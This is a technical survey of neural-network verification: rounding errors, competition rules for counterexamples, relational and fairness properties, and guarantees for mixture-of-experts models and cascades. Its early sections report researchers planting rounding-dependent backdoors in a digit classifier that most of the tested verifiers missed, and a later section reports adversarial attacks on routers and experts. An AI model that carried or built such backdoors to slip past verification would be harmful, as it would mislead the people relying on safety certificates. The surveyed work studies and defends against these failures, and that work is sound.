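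Careful verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up. These bounds hold for the exact result and for a computer that adds the numbers in the same order, but they may not hold for a computer that uses a different order. For example, a verifier that computes 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gets 2 and then 2²⁴ + 2. Neither step needs rounding, so its lower and upper bounds are both 2²⁴ + 2. A computer that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the 1s one at a time rounds back to 2²⁴ after each addition, so its answer is outside the verifier's bounds.

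In practice, the order depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes together. On parallel hardware, it can change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard in general.

To show that this matters, they planted backdoors in a classifier for handwritten digits. They added units that compute sums like these and make the network give wrong answers when the result indicates a certain precision or order. One altered network labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another labelled 0.11% correctly when a graphics processor handled the images one at a time and 98.11% when it handled them in batches of ten.

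Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. One of the verifiers was β-CROWN, whose methods the competition winner α,β-CROWN uses. All ten configurations missed a backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of three that depend on order, but they all caught the easiest of the three. The hardest order-dependent backdoor never became active in the eight environments they tried, but the precision backdoor did, and the network was then wrong on nearly every image.

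These networks were sabotaged, so the experiment doesn't measure how often rounding changes the label in an ordinary network. The result matters most to someone who receives a model from a supplier they don't trust. But false certificates can also occur without sabotage. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found inputs that exposed false results from two verifiers by searching very close to where the label changes.

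Smaller cells do not solve this problem. If every proof concerns the exact network, then so does the combined result.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the computer. If the computer always adds in the same order, a verifier can use that order with the same precision and rounding rules, and its bounds then hold for the network as it runs on that computer.

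One can also verify the program code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems about neural-network code. In the basic set-up, CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 false alarms. ESBMC gave no wrong answers but settled only 162 problems, running out of time or memory on the rest.

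Murray (2026) presents a faster method in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, with error bounds that hold for any order of addition. It uses the margin, the difference between the winning label's score and a competing label's score. For the exact network, one can calculate a Lipschitz constant L such that the margin falls by at most L × ε when the input moves a distance of up to ε. If the margin at an input is larger than L × ε, the label cannot change within that distance.

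The running network has no such constant, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Its output changes in small steps, so the continuity argument for missing edges doesn't strictly apply to it either. Murray keeps the exact network's L and subtracts two bounds on the rounding error. One is for the input itself (E₁), and the other is for the worst case anywhere within distance ε (E₂). The certificate requires

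margin − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

For instance, if the margin is 0.5, L is 1 and ε is 0.3, then 0.2 remains for rounding. A certificate is possible if the error bounds add up to 0.05, but not if they add up to 0.25.

Murray first examined an existing certifier that is formally proved correct for exact arithmetic but ignores rounding in the network. For three ordinary image classifiers, a search among test images at the usual values of ε found no false certificates. Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to each number in its last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. The classifier still labelled 98.33% of the images correctly, and the existing certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of those certified images, the search found a nearby image that the running network labelled differently, and Murray's certifier rejects all 24.

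Allowing for rounding usually lowers the share of test inputs with a certificate only slightly. The share fell by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points on five of six models, but from 46.1% to 18.9% on the sixth, a CIFAR-10 classifier. Measuring before deployment how much the 32-bit network differs from a 64-bit version raised this to 33.0%. The method certified no inputs in 16-bit arithmetic.

This only partly answers Szász and colleagues. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it does not. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and the theory assumes standard rounding rules. Murray leaves fused operators, which merge several steps into one, and reduced-precision accelerators to future work.

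### Disputed counterexamples

Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a counterexample is real. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so they calculated the 2025 contest results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

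A tolerance on inputs can make a true property count as false. For example, the network f(x) = x with inputs from 0 to 1 satisfies the property that the output is at most 1. But if the judges accept inputs up to 10⁻⁶ outside that range, x = 1.0000005 counts as a counterexample. One verifier could then prove the property and another could refute it, and both would be right under the rules.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues removed the tolerance on inputs and added a separate category for outputs that narrowly miss. The organisers run the network on the submitted input, using a fixed version of a standard program, and judge the resulting output.

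| Input | Output in the organisers' run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within the allowed range | 1.00001 | Valid counterexample; it overrules other verifiers' proofs |
| Within the allowed range | 0.99995 | Full points, because it misses by less than 10⁻⁴; other verifiers' proofs stand |
| Within the allowed range | 0.9 | Incorrect |
| Outside the allowed range | Any | Incorrect |

The distinction matters to the contestants because a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Two contradictory answers can still both earn full points, but a counterexample that is almost valid no longer counts as proof that the property is false.

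The organisers' run also uses rounded arithmetic. If the exact output is 1 and the run returns 1.0000001, a counterexample that exists only in rounded arithmetic overrides a correct proof about the exact network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that using a fixed program makes the verdicts reproducible, but that the verdicts in such borderline cases still depend on the program.

Test problems with known answers avoid the need for a judge. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, generate such problems in several ways. For one type, they calculate the distance from an input to the nearest point where the label can change, and choose a cell that ends just short of it. The property is then true, but with almost no room to spare. For another, they use the difference

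max(0, s + b) − max(0, s + c), where b is larger than c.

This is never negative for any s, so adding a positive constant makes the output always positive. As in the earlier examples, separate bounds on the two terms may be too loose to show this. Using these problems, Troxell and colleagues found several faults in how popular verifiers handle numerical tolerances, as well as a programming bug.

Engineers can avoid most borderline cases by proving slightly more than they need. Suppose the running network's output must not exceed 1, and rounding can change it by at most 0.001 anywhere in the input range. Proving a limit of 0.999 for the exact network in every cell is then enough. The covering theorem extends that limit to the whole range, and the remaining 0.001 allows for rounding.

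## Which properties fail to combine even when every region is verified?

A relational property can fail for the whole model even if the cells cover every input and every proof is correct, because the two inputs it compares may lie in different cells.

Suppose a function returns 0 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 for inputs from 0.5 upwards, and we require that inputs at most 0.1 apart give outputs at most 0.5 apart. If we split the range from 0 to 1 into the inputs below 0.5 and the rest, the output is constant in each cell, so both cells pass. But the inputs 0.49 and 0.51 give 0 and 1, which breaks the requirement. Neither proof covers this pair because the two inputs are in different cells.

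A property of pairs concerns D × D, the set of all pairs (x, y) with both inputs in the allowed set D. Proofs within cells cover only the pairs in C₁ × C₁, C₂ × C₂ and so on. The covering theorem relied on some cell containing x. The same argument for pairs would need a single cell that contains both x and y, and no such cell exists for a straddling pair.

Most pairs of inputs lie in different cells. If n cells have equal volume and we draw two inputs at random, the chance that they share a cell is 1/n. Similar inputs share a cell more often, but how often depends on the number of coordinates. Suppose the second input differs from the first by a random amount in each coordinate, up to a tenth of a cell's width. With five coordinates, about 77% of such pairs stay within one cell. With the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, about three in 10¹⁸ do.

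### Four properties of pairs

| Property | Inputs to compare | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Global robustness | Any two inputs at most ε apart | The outputs differ by at most δ |
| Limited rate of change | Any two inputs | The outputs differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs |
| Monotonicity | Two inputs that differ in one chosen attribute | The input with the higher value does not get the lower output |
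| Individual fairness | Two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender | Both get the same label |

In credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of medicine, regulators require monotonicity, meaning that a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking monotonicity for an arbitrary trained network is exactly as hard as certifying robustness, so the same solvers apply.

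Such specifications are easy to get wrong. Boetius and Leue's formula for monotonicity orders two inputs by the chosen attribute but lets all their other attributes differ. Taken literally, it requires any two inputs with the same value of the chosen attribute to give the same output, so the other attributes could not affect the result.

Global robustness can fail where two verified cells meet, even if the function is continuous. Suppose f is 0 up to 0.45, rises steadily to 2 at 0.55 and then stays there. The property requires that inputs at most 0.1 apart have outputs that differ by at most 1. We split the inputs at 0.5, where f equals 1, and include 0.5 in both cells. The output ranges from 0 to 1 in the left cell and from 1 to 2 in the right, so both cells pass. But 0.45 and 0.55 are 0.1 apart, and their outputs differ by 2.

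The cell proofs still give a weaker guarantee. The shared point 0.5 lies between the two inputs, so the output changes by at most 1 on each side of it and by at most 2 overall. In a grid of closed boxes wider than ε, the line between two similar inputs crosses at most one inner edge per coordinate. With n coordinates, it passes through at most n + 1 cells, so the limit for the whole model is (n + 1) × δ. That may be acceptable for five coordinates, but for 784 pixels the limit is 785 times the one we proved for each cell.

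### Limits on the rate of change combine

A limit on the rate of change does not weaken in this way. Suppose D is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two inputs in D stays in D. Suppose also that finitely many closed cells cover D, and that within each cell the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between them. Then the same limit K holds for any two inputs in D.

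To prove this, take two inputs x and y and follow the straight line from x to y.

1. Choose a cell that contains x and go to the last point on the line that belongs to this cell. The cell is closed, so such a point exists; call it p. Both x and p lie in the cell, so the output changes by at most K times the distance from x to p.
2. If p is not y, the rest of the line lies in other cells. There are finitely many of them, so at least one contains points beyond p that are as close to p as we like. That cell is closed, so it also contains p.
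3. Go from p to the last point on the line in that cell, and continue in the same way. We never return to a cell that we have left, so we reach y after at most as many steps as there are cells.

The steps follow one another along a line, so their lengths add up to the distance from x to y. The output therefore changes by at most K times that distance.

This argument does not apply to the function with a jump because its left cell is not closed. If we add the point 0.5 to that cell, the cell contains the jump and fails. For a continuous function, missing edges are harmless here too.

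The same step-by-step argument applies to monotonicity. Along a line where only the chosen attribute increases, the output does not decrease in any step, so it does not decrease overall.

This argument suits ReLU networks well because the active and inactive cases of their units divide the input space into finitely many closed cells, and we can calculate the slopes in each cell from the weights. For example, the earlier network max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) equals 2x₁ on one side of the diagonal and x₁ + x₂ on the other. On either side, changing x₁ and x₂ by at most 0.01 each changes the output by at most 0.02. The theorem extends this bound to changes that cross the diagonal.

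A rate limit of K therefore gives global robustness with δ = K × ε, without comparing any pairs across cells. But the steepest place in the whole input space sets K for every input, so a network with one steep spot gets a weak guarantee everywhere, even if its output is nearly flat elsewhere. There may also be too many cells to examine one by one.

The theorem also needs a convex domain. Suppose the allowed inputs form two cells, the numbers from 0 to 0.4 and the numbers from 0.6 to 1, and f is 0 on the first cell and 1 on the second. The rate of change is 0 within each cell, yet the output changes by 1 between 0.4 and 0.6. The bounds on the cells don't limit this change because the points between 0.4 and 0.6 are not allowed inputs and so belong to neither cell.

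Attributes such as gender create gaps of this kind. If the data code gender as 0 or 1, separate limits on how much the output varies among women and among men don't limit how much it differs between a woman and a man. One can let the code take every value from 0 to 1 and verify the limit K on that larger domain, but then the proof must also cover inputs that don't correspond to any person.

The theorem also does not cover discontinuous functions. A classifier's label jumps even when its scores are continuous, and the output of a mixture of experts can jump when the router switches experts.

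### Covering the pairs

When no rate limit is available, or K is too large to be useful, we can treat each pair as a single input and cover D × D. With N cells, this means checking N² combinations of one cell for x and one for y. If the order of the two inputs doesn't matter, N(N + 1)/2 are enough, which reduces the 10 billion combinations for the five-input grid to about 5 billion.

Global robustness compares only similar inputs, so pairs of distant boxes don't need to be checked. With ten slices per side and ε no larger than the width of one slice, both inputs lie in the same box or in boxes that touch. That leaves about 8.7 million combinations for the five-input grid, which is a large reduction. But with n inputs, a box in the middle of the grid touches 3ⁿ − 1 others, or about 10³⁷⁴ for 784 pixels.

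Boetius and Leue instead describe a pair as an input and a displacement of at most ε in each coordinate. If we split only the first input, N checks are enough, because each one covers all permitted displacements, including those that lead out of the cell. But each check involves two copies of the network and twice as many input variables.

Bounding the two copies separately gives a loose bound on their difference. Take f(x) = x with inputs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01. Each copy can return anything from 0 to 1, so separate bounds allow a difference of 1, although the true difference is at most 0.01. Fukuda and colleagues therefore bound the difference itself, as TwoSafe does, and work unit by unit. If a ReLU's input is larger by d in the first copy than in the second, its output is larger by between 0 and d.

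The verifier SABRE splits the problem by which copy has the larger input to a chosen unit. On 817 problems about aircraft advice, digits, small pictures and traffic signs, it solved more and took less time than methods that split the units of each copy separately. The split still leaves some approximation, so SABRE can fail to prove a true property.

Relational verifiers need extra code to copy the network, link the inputs and compare the outputs, and mistakes in this code could produce false proofs. One response is to use a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The 2026 programme of CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification, includes *The Rocq-NN-Roll Prover*, on sound verification of relational properties in one such assistant, Rocq.

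### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

If global robustness means that no small change to an input alters the label, only a classifier that gives every input the same label is globally robust.

If pixels have 256 levels of brightness, and changing any number of pixels by one level each never changes a picture's label, then a picture of a dog must have the same label as a picture of a cat of the same size. Moving every pixel that differs one level towards its value in the cat picture keeps the label the same, and repeating this at most 255 times turns the dog picture into the cat picture.

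The result also holds for continuous inputs, even if the size of the permitted change varies between inputs. Suppose that every input in D has some neighbourhood, however small, in which the label stays the same. Let A be the set of inputs labelled "dog". Every input in A then has a neighbourhood within A, and every other input has a neighbourhood outside A, so both A and the rest of D are open sets. D is connected if it cannot be divided into two non-empty open sets that do not overlap, so if D is connected, one of these two sets must be empty. Either every input is labelled "dog" or none is. The same argument applies to every other label, so all inputs in D have the same label.

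Workable definitions must therefore allow some changes near the boundary between labels. The definition in the table above limits the change in the scores and ignores the label. Boetius and Leue also describe a version with an extra label that means "not robust here". Two similar inputs may then get different labels only if at least one of them gets the extra label, so the regions for "dog" and "cat" must be more than ε apart, with the extra label in between. A network that always gives the extra label also passes, so one must also measure how often the network gives any other label.

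Another approach exempts inputs on which the network has low confidence. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses the highest probability in the network's final softmax layer as its confidence. If the confidence for an input exceeds a threshold κ, every similar input must get the same label. Only one input of the pair has to exceed the threshold, whereas the later tool TwoSafe requires high confidence for both. *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) looks for the smallest bound at which a classifier is globally robust, so the user doesn't have to guess it.

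Athavale and colleagues tested their definition on four networks with up to 50 neurons by running two copies of each in the verifier Marabou. For a network that rates credit risk from German data, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proofs above 0.75. The networks for income, law-school results and reoffending passed at thresholds above 0.5, and each proof took at most 50 seconds.

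I think the proofs for thresholds near 0.5 show little. With two labels, the confidence is never below 0.5, so a threshold just above that exempts very few inputs. A network can then pass the test for sizeable changes only if it gives almost every input the same label, by the argument about dogs and cats. The income network is 77% accurate, and always predicting the lower income bracket would be nearly as accurate on that data.

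The method also gets weaker as the number of labels grows. Marabou can't handle softmax directly, so Athavale and colleagues replace it with an approximation made of straight lines. To guarantee the property at a threshold κ, they prove it for the approximate network at a lower threshold. With their settings, the difference is 0.01 for two labels, 0.34 for five and 0.51 for ten. This general allowance leaves almost nothing to guarantee at ten labels, because confidence cannot exceed 1.

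### Fairness without straddling pairs

Individual fairness is a relational property that verifiers can check cell by cell, because we know in advance how the two inputs differ. Suppose gender is the protected attribute, so each pair of people we compare differs only in gender. If we split only on other attributes, both people always fall in the same cell, and proofs for all the cells combine into a proof for the whole model. If we made one cell for women and one for men, no cell would contain a pair to compare, so every cell would pass even if the network treated women and men differently.

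*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) splits attributes into ranges of limited width. It also allows a stricter version of fairness in which two people count as similar if, say, their ages differ by up to five years. A cut at age 40 would put a 39-year-old and a 41-year-old in different regions, so Fairify does not split an attribute that the specification relaxes in this way.

The published algorithm has no such exception for the protected attribute. In one of the examples, race stays whole because it has five codes and the ranges can be about ten wide. If the protected attribute were age in single years, the algorithm would split it and miss pairs whose ages fall in different ranges.

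Athavale and colleagues criticise partitioning by category because two similar inputs with different labels can end up in different cells. This is a good reason not to use it for robustness, but it doesn't undermine a proof of strict fairness, because strict fairness compares only people who agree on every attribute the verifier splits.

Fairify's evaluation covered 25 networks that predict bank customers' decisions, credit risk and income. A general-purpose solver, given the whole problem and 30 hours per network, could determine fairness for only one. Splitting the inputs into 201 to 16,000 cells did not help on its own. Fairify also removes the units that stay inactive throughout a cell, which makes the network smaller for that cell. With both steps and 30 minutes per network, it reached a verdict on 19 of the 25, and all 19 were unfair. One of the credit networks was provably fair in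 199 of 201 cells, but the other two cells each contained a counterexample.

If a cell is still too hard to verify, Fairify removes further units that are merely unlikely to be active. A proof then applies only to the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan accept this and suggest deploying that network instead of the original.

A single counterexample shows that a network is unfair but not how widespread the problem is. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) therefore calculates the share of possible pairs that the network provably treats alike. For each cell, it computes one range of outputs for each value of the protected attribute. If both ranges lie entirely on the same side of the decision threshold, the network treats every pair in the cell equally. If they lie entirely on opposite sides, it treats every pair unequally. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the cell again, up to a limit. Each pair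 belongs to only one cell, so FairQuant can add the shares from separate cells.

Their worked example is a small network for hiring. It takes an interview score s from 1 to 5, gender g (0 for a woman, 1 for a man) and years of experience e from 0 to 5, which makes 30 pairs. It computes

0.2 × max(0, 2s + 0.5g + 1.2e) − max(0, −0.2s + 0.7g + 0.4e)

and recommends the applicant if the result is above 0. With a score of 1 and three years' experience, a woman gets 0.12 and a man gets −0.48, so the network is unfair. FairQuant first splits on the interview score. It proves that everyone with a score of 4 or 5 gets a positive result, which settles 12 pairs, or 40%. Another split settles the six pairs with a score of 3. The counterexample lies in the remaining cell, with scores of 1 and 2, so further splits can raise the share of fair pairs but can never produce a proof of fairness for the whole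 network.

Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks, including the 25 from Fairify, with the following results.

| Data | Networks | Input attributes | Hidden units in largest network | Pairs proved fair | Pairs proved unfair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 8 | 16 | 300 | 84–96% | 0% | 4–16% |
| German credit | 5 | 20 | 124 | 33–99.8% | 0% | 0.2–67% |
| Income | 12 | 13 | 200 | 19–91% | 0% | 9–81% |
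| Reoffending | 7 | 6 | 10,000 | 97–98% | 2–3% | 0% |

FairQuant found counterexamples for all 32 networks, even the credit network for which it proved 99.8% of pairs fair. After 15 splits, it starts sampling pairs from a cell, and if it finds a counterexample, it counts the whole cell as undecided. The zeros for unfair pairs therefore mean only that it found no cell in which every pair is treated unequally.

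The largest networks were among the easiest for FairQuant to settle. It needed 101 seconds for the network with 10,000 hidden units on the reoffending data, which have only six attributes. It left 81% of pairs undecided for an income network with 128 hidden units but 13 attributes.

The percentages give equal weight to every combination of attribute values, including many that no real person has. A network that treats 98% of these combinations fairly might treat a different, possibly much smaller, share of actual defendants fairly. Kim and colleagues note that the method could use real population figures instead.

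Confidence thresholds can also turn a failed fairness proof into a limited guarantee. For one network that predicts reoffending, Athavale and colleagues found people whose label depended on their ethnicity even at a confidence above 0.99. They obtained a proof at 0.999 after almost three hours, but it doesn't cover anyone whose label is predicted with lower confidence.

Even a complete proof of individual fairness may establish little. Boetius and Leue call this criterion overly simplistic, because developers can satisfy it by withholding the protected attribute from the network. Two inputs that differ only in that attribute then always get the same label, but the network may still infer gender or ethnicity from the other attributes.

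## Do safe experts make a safe mixture?

If the router passes each input to a single expert, the mixture is safe exactly when every expert is safe on the inputs it receives. If the mixture averages its experts' outputs, safe experts can still produce an unsafe result. An output is safe here if it lies in the allowed set S(x), which assumes that we can check the output, as with a steering angle or a list of scores.

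### One expert per input

Let fᵢ be the function that expert i computes and Rᵢ its routing region. If each fᵢ is safe on Rᵢ, the mixture is safe by the covering theorem, with the routing regions as the cells. Conversely, if fᵢ(x) is unsafe for some x in Rᵢ, the mixture returns that unsafe output. If the router breaks ties at random, a tied input belongs to the region of every tied expert, so each of them must be safe on that input.

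However, engineers may verify expert i on a region Vᵢ that they chose before they knew which inputs the router would send to it. The proof then covers all of those inputs only if Rᵢ lies inside Vᵢ.

Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 1, and we have proved expert A safe up to 0.5 and expert B safe from 0.5 upwards. The two proofs together cover every input. But if the router switches from A to B at 0.6, A handles the inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, where we have proved only B safe.

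If two experts' safety proofs cover overlapping inputs, the border between the experts can move within the overlap without invalidating either proof. For example, if A is proven safe up to 0.7 and B from 0.4 upwards, the router can switch anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7. Developers need this margin because retraining the router, or just rounding its parameters, shifts the borders, sometimes drastically. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) gives an example in which the router's weights vary only gradually with a parameter θ, but the choice between two experts depends on the sign of sin(x/θ). When θ is close to 0, a tiny change in θ reverses the choice for many inputs.

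If every expert is safe on all allowed inputs, routing errors cannot make the mixture unsafe, though they can still make its answers worse. This arrangement is the most robust, but it also takes the most work to verify, since each expert needs a proof for the whole input space.

Verifying each expert on its actual routing region takes less computation. Routers commonly compute each score as a weighted sum of the numbers they receive. The router selects expert i where that expert's score is at least as high as every other score, so each comparison is a linear inequality. A verifier can add these inequalities to the problem and search for an unsafe output of expert i only where they all hold. A top-1 mixture of eight experts then needs eight proofs, which together cover the whole input space.

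### When the mixture takes an average

The weighted average of the experts' outputs is safe for x if every expert with a positive weight returns a safe output and S(x) is convex, meaning that every point on the line between two safe outputs is also safe.

With two experts, the average lies on the line segment between their outputs, so it is safe because the safe set is convex. With three, the average of the first two outputs, with weights w₁/(w₁ + w₂) and w₂/(w₁ + w₂), is safe for the same reason. The full average lies on the line segment between that point and the third output, so it is safe too. More experts can be added in the same way. Under top-k routing, the experts that don't run have weight 0, so only the k chosen experts need to be safe at x.

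Upper and lower limits on an output define a convex set, as does any list of linear inequalities, but safe outputs do not always form one. For example, when a car approaches an obstacle, one expert may steer 30° left (−30°) and another 30° right (+30°). Either command avoids the obstacle, but with equal weights the average is 0°, and the car hits it.

Classifiers can fail in the same way. Suppose two experts score the classes A, B and C, the highest score wins, and the specification forbids C. One expert returns (5, 0, 4) and picks A, while the other returns (0, 5, 4) and picks B. Their average is (2.5, 2.5, 4), so the mixture picks C. This happens because both experts scored C a close second, while each gave the other's first choice a 0.

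Averaging probabilities instead of scores avoids the problem in this example, because softmax gives C only 0.27 in both lists, while A and B each average 0.37. But this doesn't always work. The probabilities (0.5, 0.05, 0.45) and (0.05, 0.5, 0.45) average to (0.275, 0.275, 0.45), so C again has the highest average.

Whether a property still holds after averaging depends on its specification. "A has the highest score" is a list of linear inequalities, so averaging preserves it, and a mixture keeps a label on which all its active experts agree. "C never has the highest score" means that A beats C or B beats C. Because of the "or", the outputs that satisfy it don't form a convex set, and their average can violate it. Katz and colleagues proved a property of this second form for the ACAS Xu networks, that "clear of conflict" is never the best advice in a certain box. Proofs for two such networks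 would not carry over to their average.

One solution is to prove a stronger property that defines a convex set of outputs, for example that every expert scores A above C, or that every expert steers at least 20° to the right. Another is to use only one expert's output for each input. Without convexity there is no general guarantee, because a safe set that isn't convex contains two outputs with an unsafe one between them. Two experts could return those two safe outputs, and their mixture could be the unsafe one.

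Convexity also reduces the number of proofs needed. If a router picks 8 of 128 experts and the safe set is convex, you need only 128 proofs, not one for every possible selection. Each proof covers one expert on the inputs for which it can be selected. In a language model, however, the experts' outputs are internal numbers, and nobody has specified a safe set of this kind for them.

### The jump when two scores tie

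Top-k routing makes the output jump where the kth and the next highest scores tie. Suppose three experts return 2, 4 and 10 near a certain input, and their softmax weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Under top-2 routing, the slightest change decides whether the second or the third expert joins the first. After rescaling, the output is either

(0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4) / 0.75 = 2.67

or

(0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 10) / 0.75 = 4.67.

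The jump of 2 is the difference between 4 and 10 multiplied by one third, the rescaled weight of the expert that changes. Dense weighting gives 4.5 at the tie and has no jump there, because all three experts contribute on both sides.

A jump does not by itself break a pointwise property. If every expert's output is at most 10, so is the mixture's on both sides of the tie. But a jump can break a relational property, such as a limit on how fast the output changes, even if every expert has been verified to satisfy it, because the jump comes from switching between experts.

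Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, studied how much of the input space lies near such jumps. The ties themselves have zero volume. Within a large ball of radius R, the share of points closer than ε to a two-way tie is roughly proportional to ε/R, and the share that close to a three-way tie is roughly proportional to (ε/R)². When ε is small compared with R, nearly all the points near a jump are therefore near a tie between only two experts.

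Tran Huu and colleagues also let an input drift at random and proved that it eventually reaches a tie with probability 1. Once the standard deviation of the accumulated noise equals the distance to the nearest border, the chance that the input has already reached a tie is at least 32%. These results do not apply to inputs that can change only by a small fixed amount, since they may never reach a border. Attackers also do not change inputs at random, as the researchers acknowledge.

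Their remedy is to include experts that narrowly miss the top k. In the simplest version of the formula, an expert whose score is ε below the kth highest gets weight 0, and the weight rises gradually to its full value as the score approaches a tie. In a small image classifier with 32 experts and top-4 routing, the ordinary model's output still jumped however small the change in the input, while the jump in the smoothed model vanished. Training adjusts ε so that on average only half an extra expert runs.

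Other routers are also continuous but have drawbacks. Soft MoE mixes tokens before the experts process them, which disturbs the left-to-right order that text generation needs. ReMoE replaces top-k selection with ReLUs, so developers have to train the router from scratch.

In a language model with 16 experts, smoothing lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 35.5 to 34.4 on unaltered text and from 44.2 to 42.9 on text that an attack had altered. But the attack raised perplexity by about 24% with ordinary routing and about 25% with smoothing, so this test shows no gain in relative robustness. Most of the improvement in perplexity remained when the developers used smoothing only during training and returned to hard top-2 routing afterwards.

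Continuous routing can make a mixture of safe experts unsafe. A top-1 router between the experts that steer −30° and +30° always avoids the obstacle, but smoothing the switch makes the command pass through 0° near the border, toward the obstacle, as with the earlier continuous controller. Continuous routing suits a convex safe set, but the router has to make a hard choice when the specification has two separate safe options.

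### Certified classifiers behind a switch

Local robustness concerns a whole neighbourhood of an input x. In a mixture, different experts may handle different parts of that neighbourhood, so a certificate for the expert that handles x is not enough.

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, found this mistake in a published method. A cascade runs several classifiers in a fixed order, each with its own sound verifier. It returns the first label that comes with a certificate and treats that certificate as valid for the whole cascade. Suppose the first classifier gets no certificate at x, and the second gets one for "cat". At a nearby input x′, the first classifier gets a certificate for "dog", so the cascade returns "dog". Both verifiers are right about their own classifiers, but the cascade's certificate at x is false because the second classifier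 doesn't handle x′.

Mangal and colleagues searched for such inputs in existing cascades. One cascade for handwritten digits was supposed to give certified, correct labels to 96.3% of the test images. The search found a nearby image with a different label for 89% of those, which left only 11.2% of the test images correct under attack. The best single classifier in that cascade had valid certificates for 95.5%, so the cascade was far less robust than the classifier alone. The drop was much smaller for a CIFAR-10 cascade, from 56.7% supposedly certified and correct to 50.1% correct under attack.

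They also proved that a form of weighted voting is sound. The winning label is certified only if its certified votes outweigh all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. With three equal votes, two certified votes for "cat" are enough, whatever the third classifier does. One certified vote for "cat" and two uncertified votes would not be enough, because the two uncertified classifiers could both change to "dog" on a nearby input.

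A switch can also work if someone verifies the switch itself. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, combined an accurate network that has no guarantees with a smaller, certified one, and added a selector that chooses between them for each input. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, extended this design to larger networks with randomised smoothing, which for images means adding random noise many times and taking a vote. The combined classifier computes

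s(x) × C(x) + (1 − s(x)) × N(x),

where C is the certified network, N is the accurate one, and the selector s(x) is either 1 or 0.

Suppose the selector provably keeps choosing C for all changes to the input up to a distance r₁, and C provably keeps its label up to a distance r₂. The whole classifier then keeps its label up to the smaller of the two distances. This is the routing-region condition applied to a neighbourhood, since every input within r₁ stays in C's routing region and C is safe within r₂. If the selector chooses N, the answer has no certificate. If the selector's vote is too close to certify, the classifier returns the label both networks agree on, or abstains.

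Horváth and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The accurate network alone labelled 83.4% of the test pictures correctly, with no certificates. The certified network alone labelled 57.2% correctly, and 42.2% were both correct and certified for changes up to distance 1, where distance is the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. One setting of the combined classifier labelled 80.0% correctly, with 28.2% both correct and certified. That is a third fewer certificates than the certified network alone, but many more correct labels. The guarantee covers only part of the inputs, but the user can see for each picture whether it applies.

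### Attacks on experts and routers

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of ordinary mixture-of-experts image models under attack rather than prove guarantees. An attacker can change an expert's output or make the router choose a different expert.

In 2022, Puigcerver and colleagues separated these effects in a bound for dense weighting. The mixture's rate of change is at most the largest rate of change of any expert, plus a term for the router. Where two experts have equal weight, the router term is

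¼ × |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| × ‖s₁ − s₂‖,

where s₁ and s₂ are the lists of numbers from which the router calculates the two scores, and ‖s₁ − s₂‖ is the distance between them. If the experts' outputs differ by 10 and the lists by 4, the router adds 10 to the bound. Doubling all the router's numbers makes the switch twice as sharp and also doubles this term. It stays small only if the two experts nearly agree where they share an input equally.

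The bound does not cover top-k routing, but Puigcerver and colleagues also tested a vision model that picks 2 of 32 experts per token. Without an attack, this model mislabelled 17.8% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 19.3% for the ordinary network its design was based on. Attacks changed many routing choices, including about half of those in one layer under the strongest attack, but the mixture still made fewer errors than the ordinary network over a wide range of attack strengths. The researchers concluded that experts on either side of a border probably give similar outputs. If so, this model's output changes only slightly when an input crosses a border, though other models may differ.

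Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the router and the experts can work against each other. They applied adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, to a CIFAR-10 classifier. When they trained only the router this way, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 37.6%, compared with 47.7% for a small ordinary network given the same training. The adversarially trained router kept its choice of experts in 76% of the attacks, but in more than half of those cases the attack still fooled the chosen experts.

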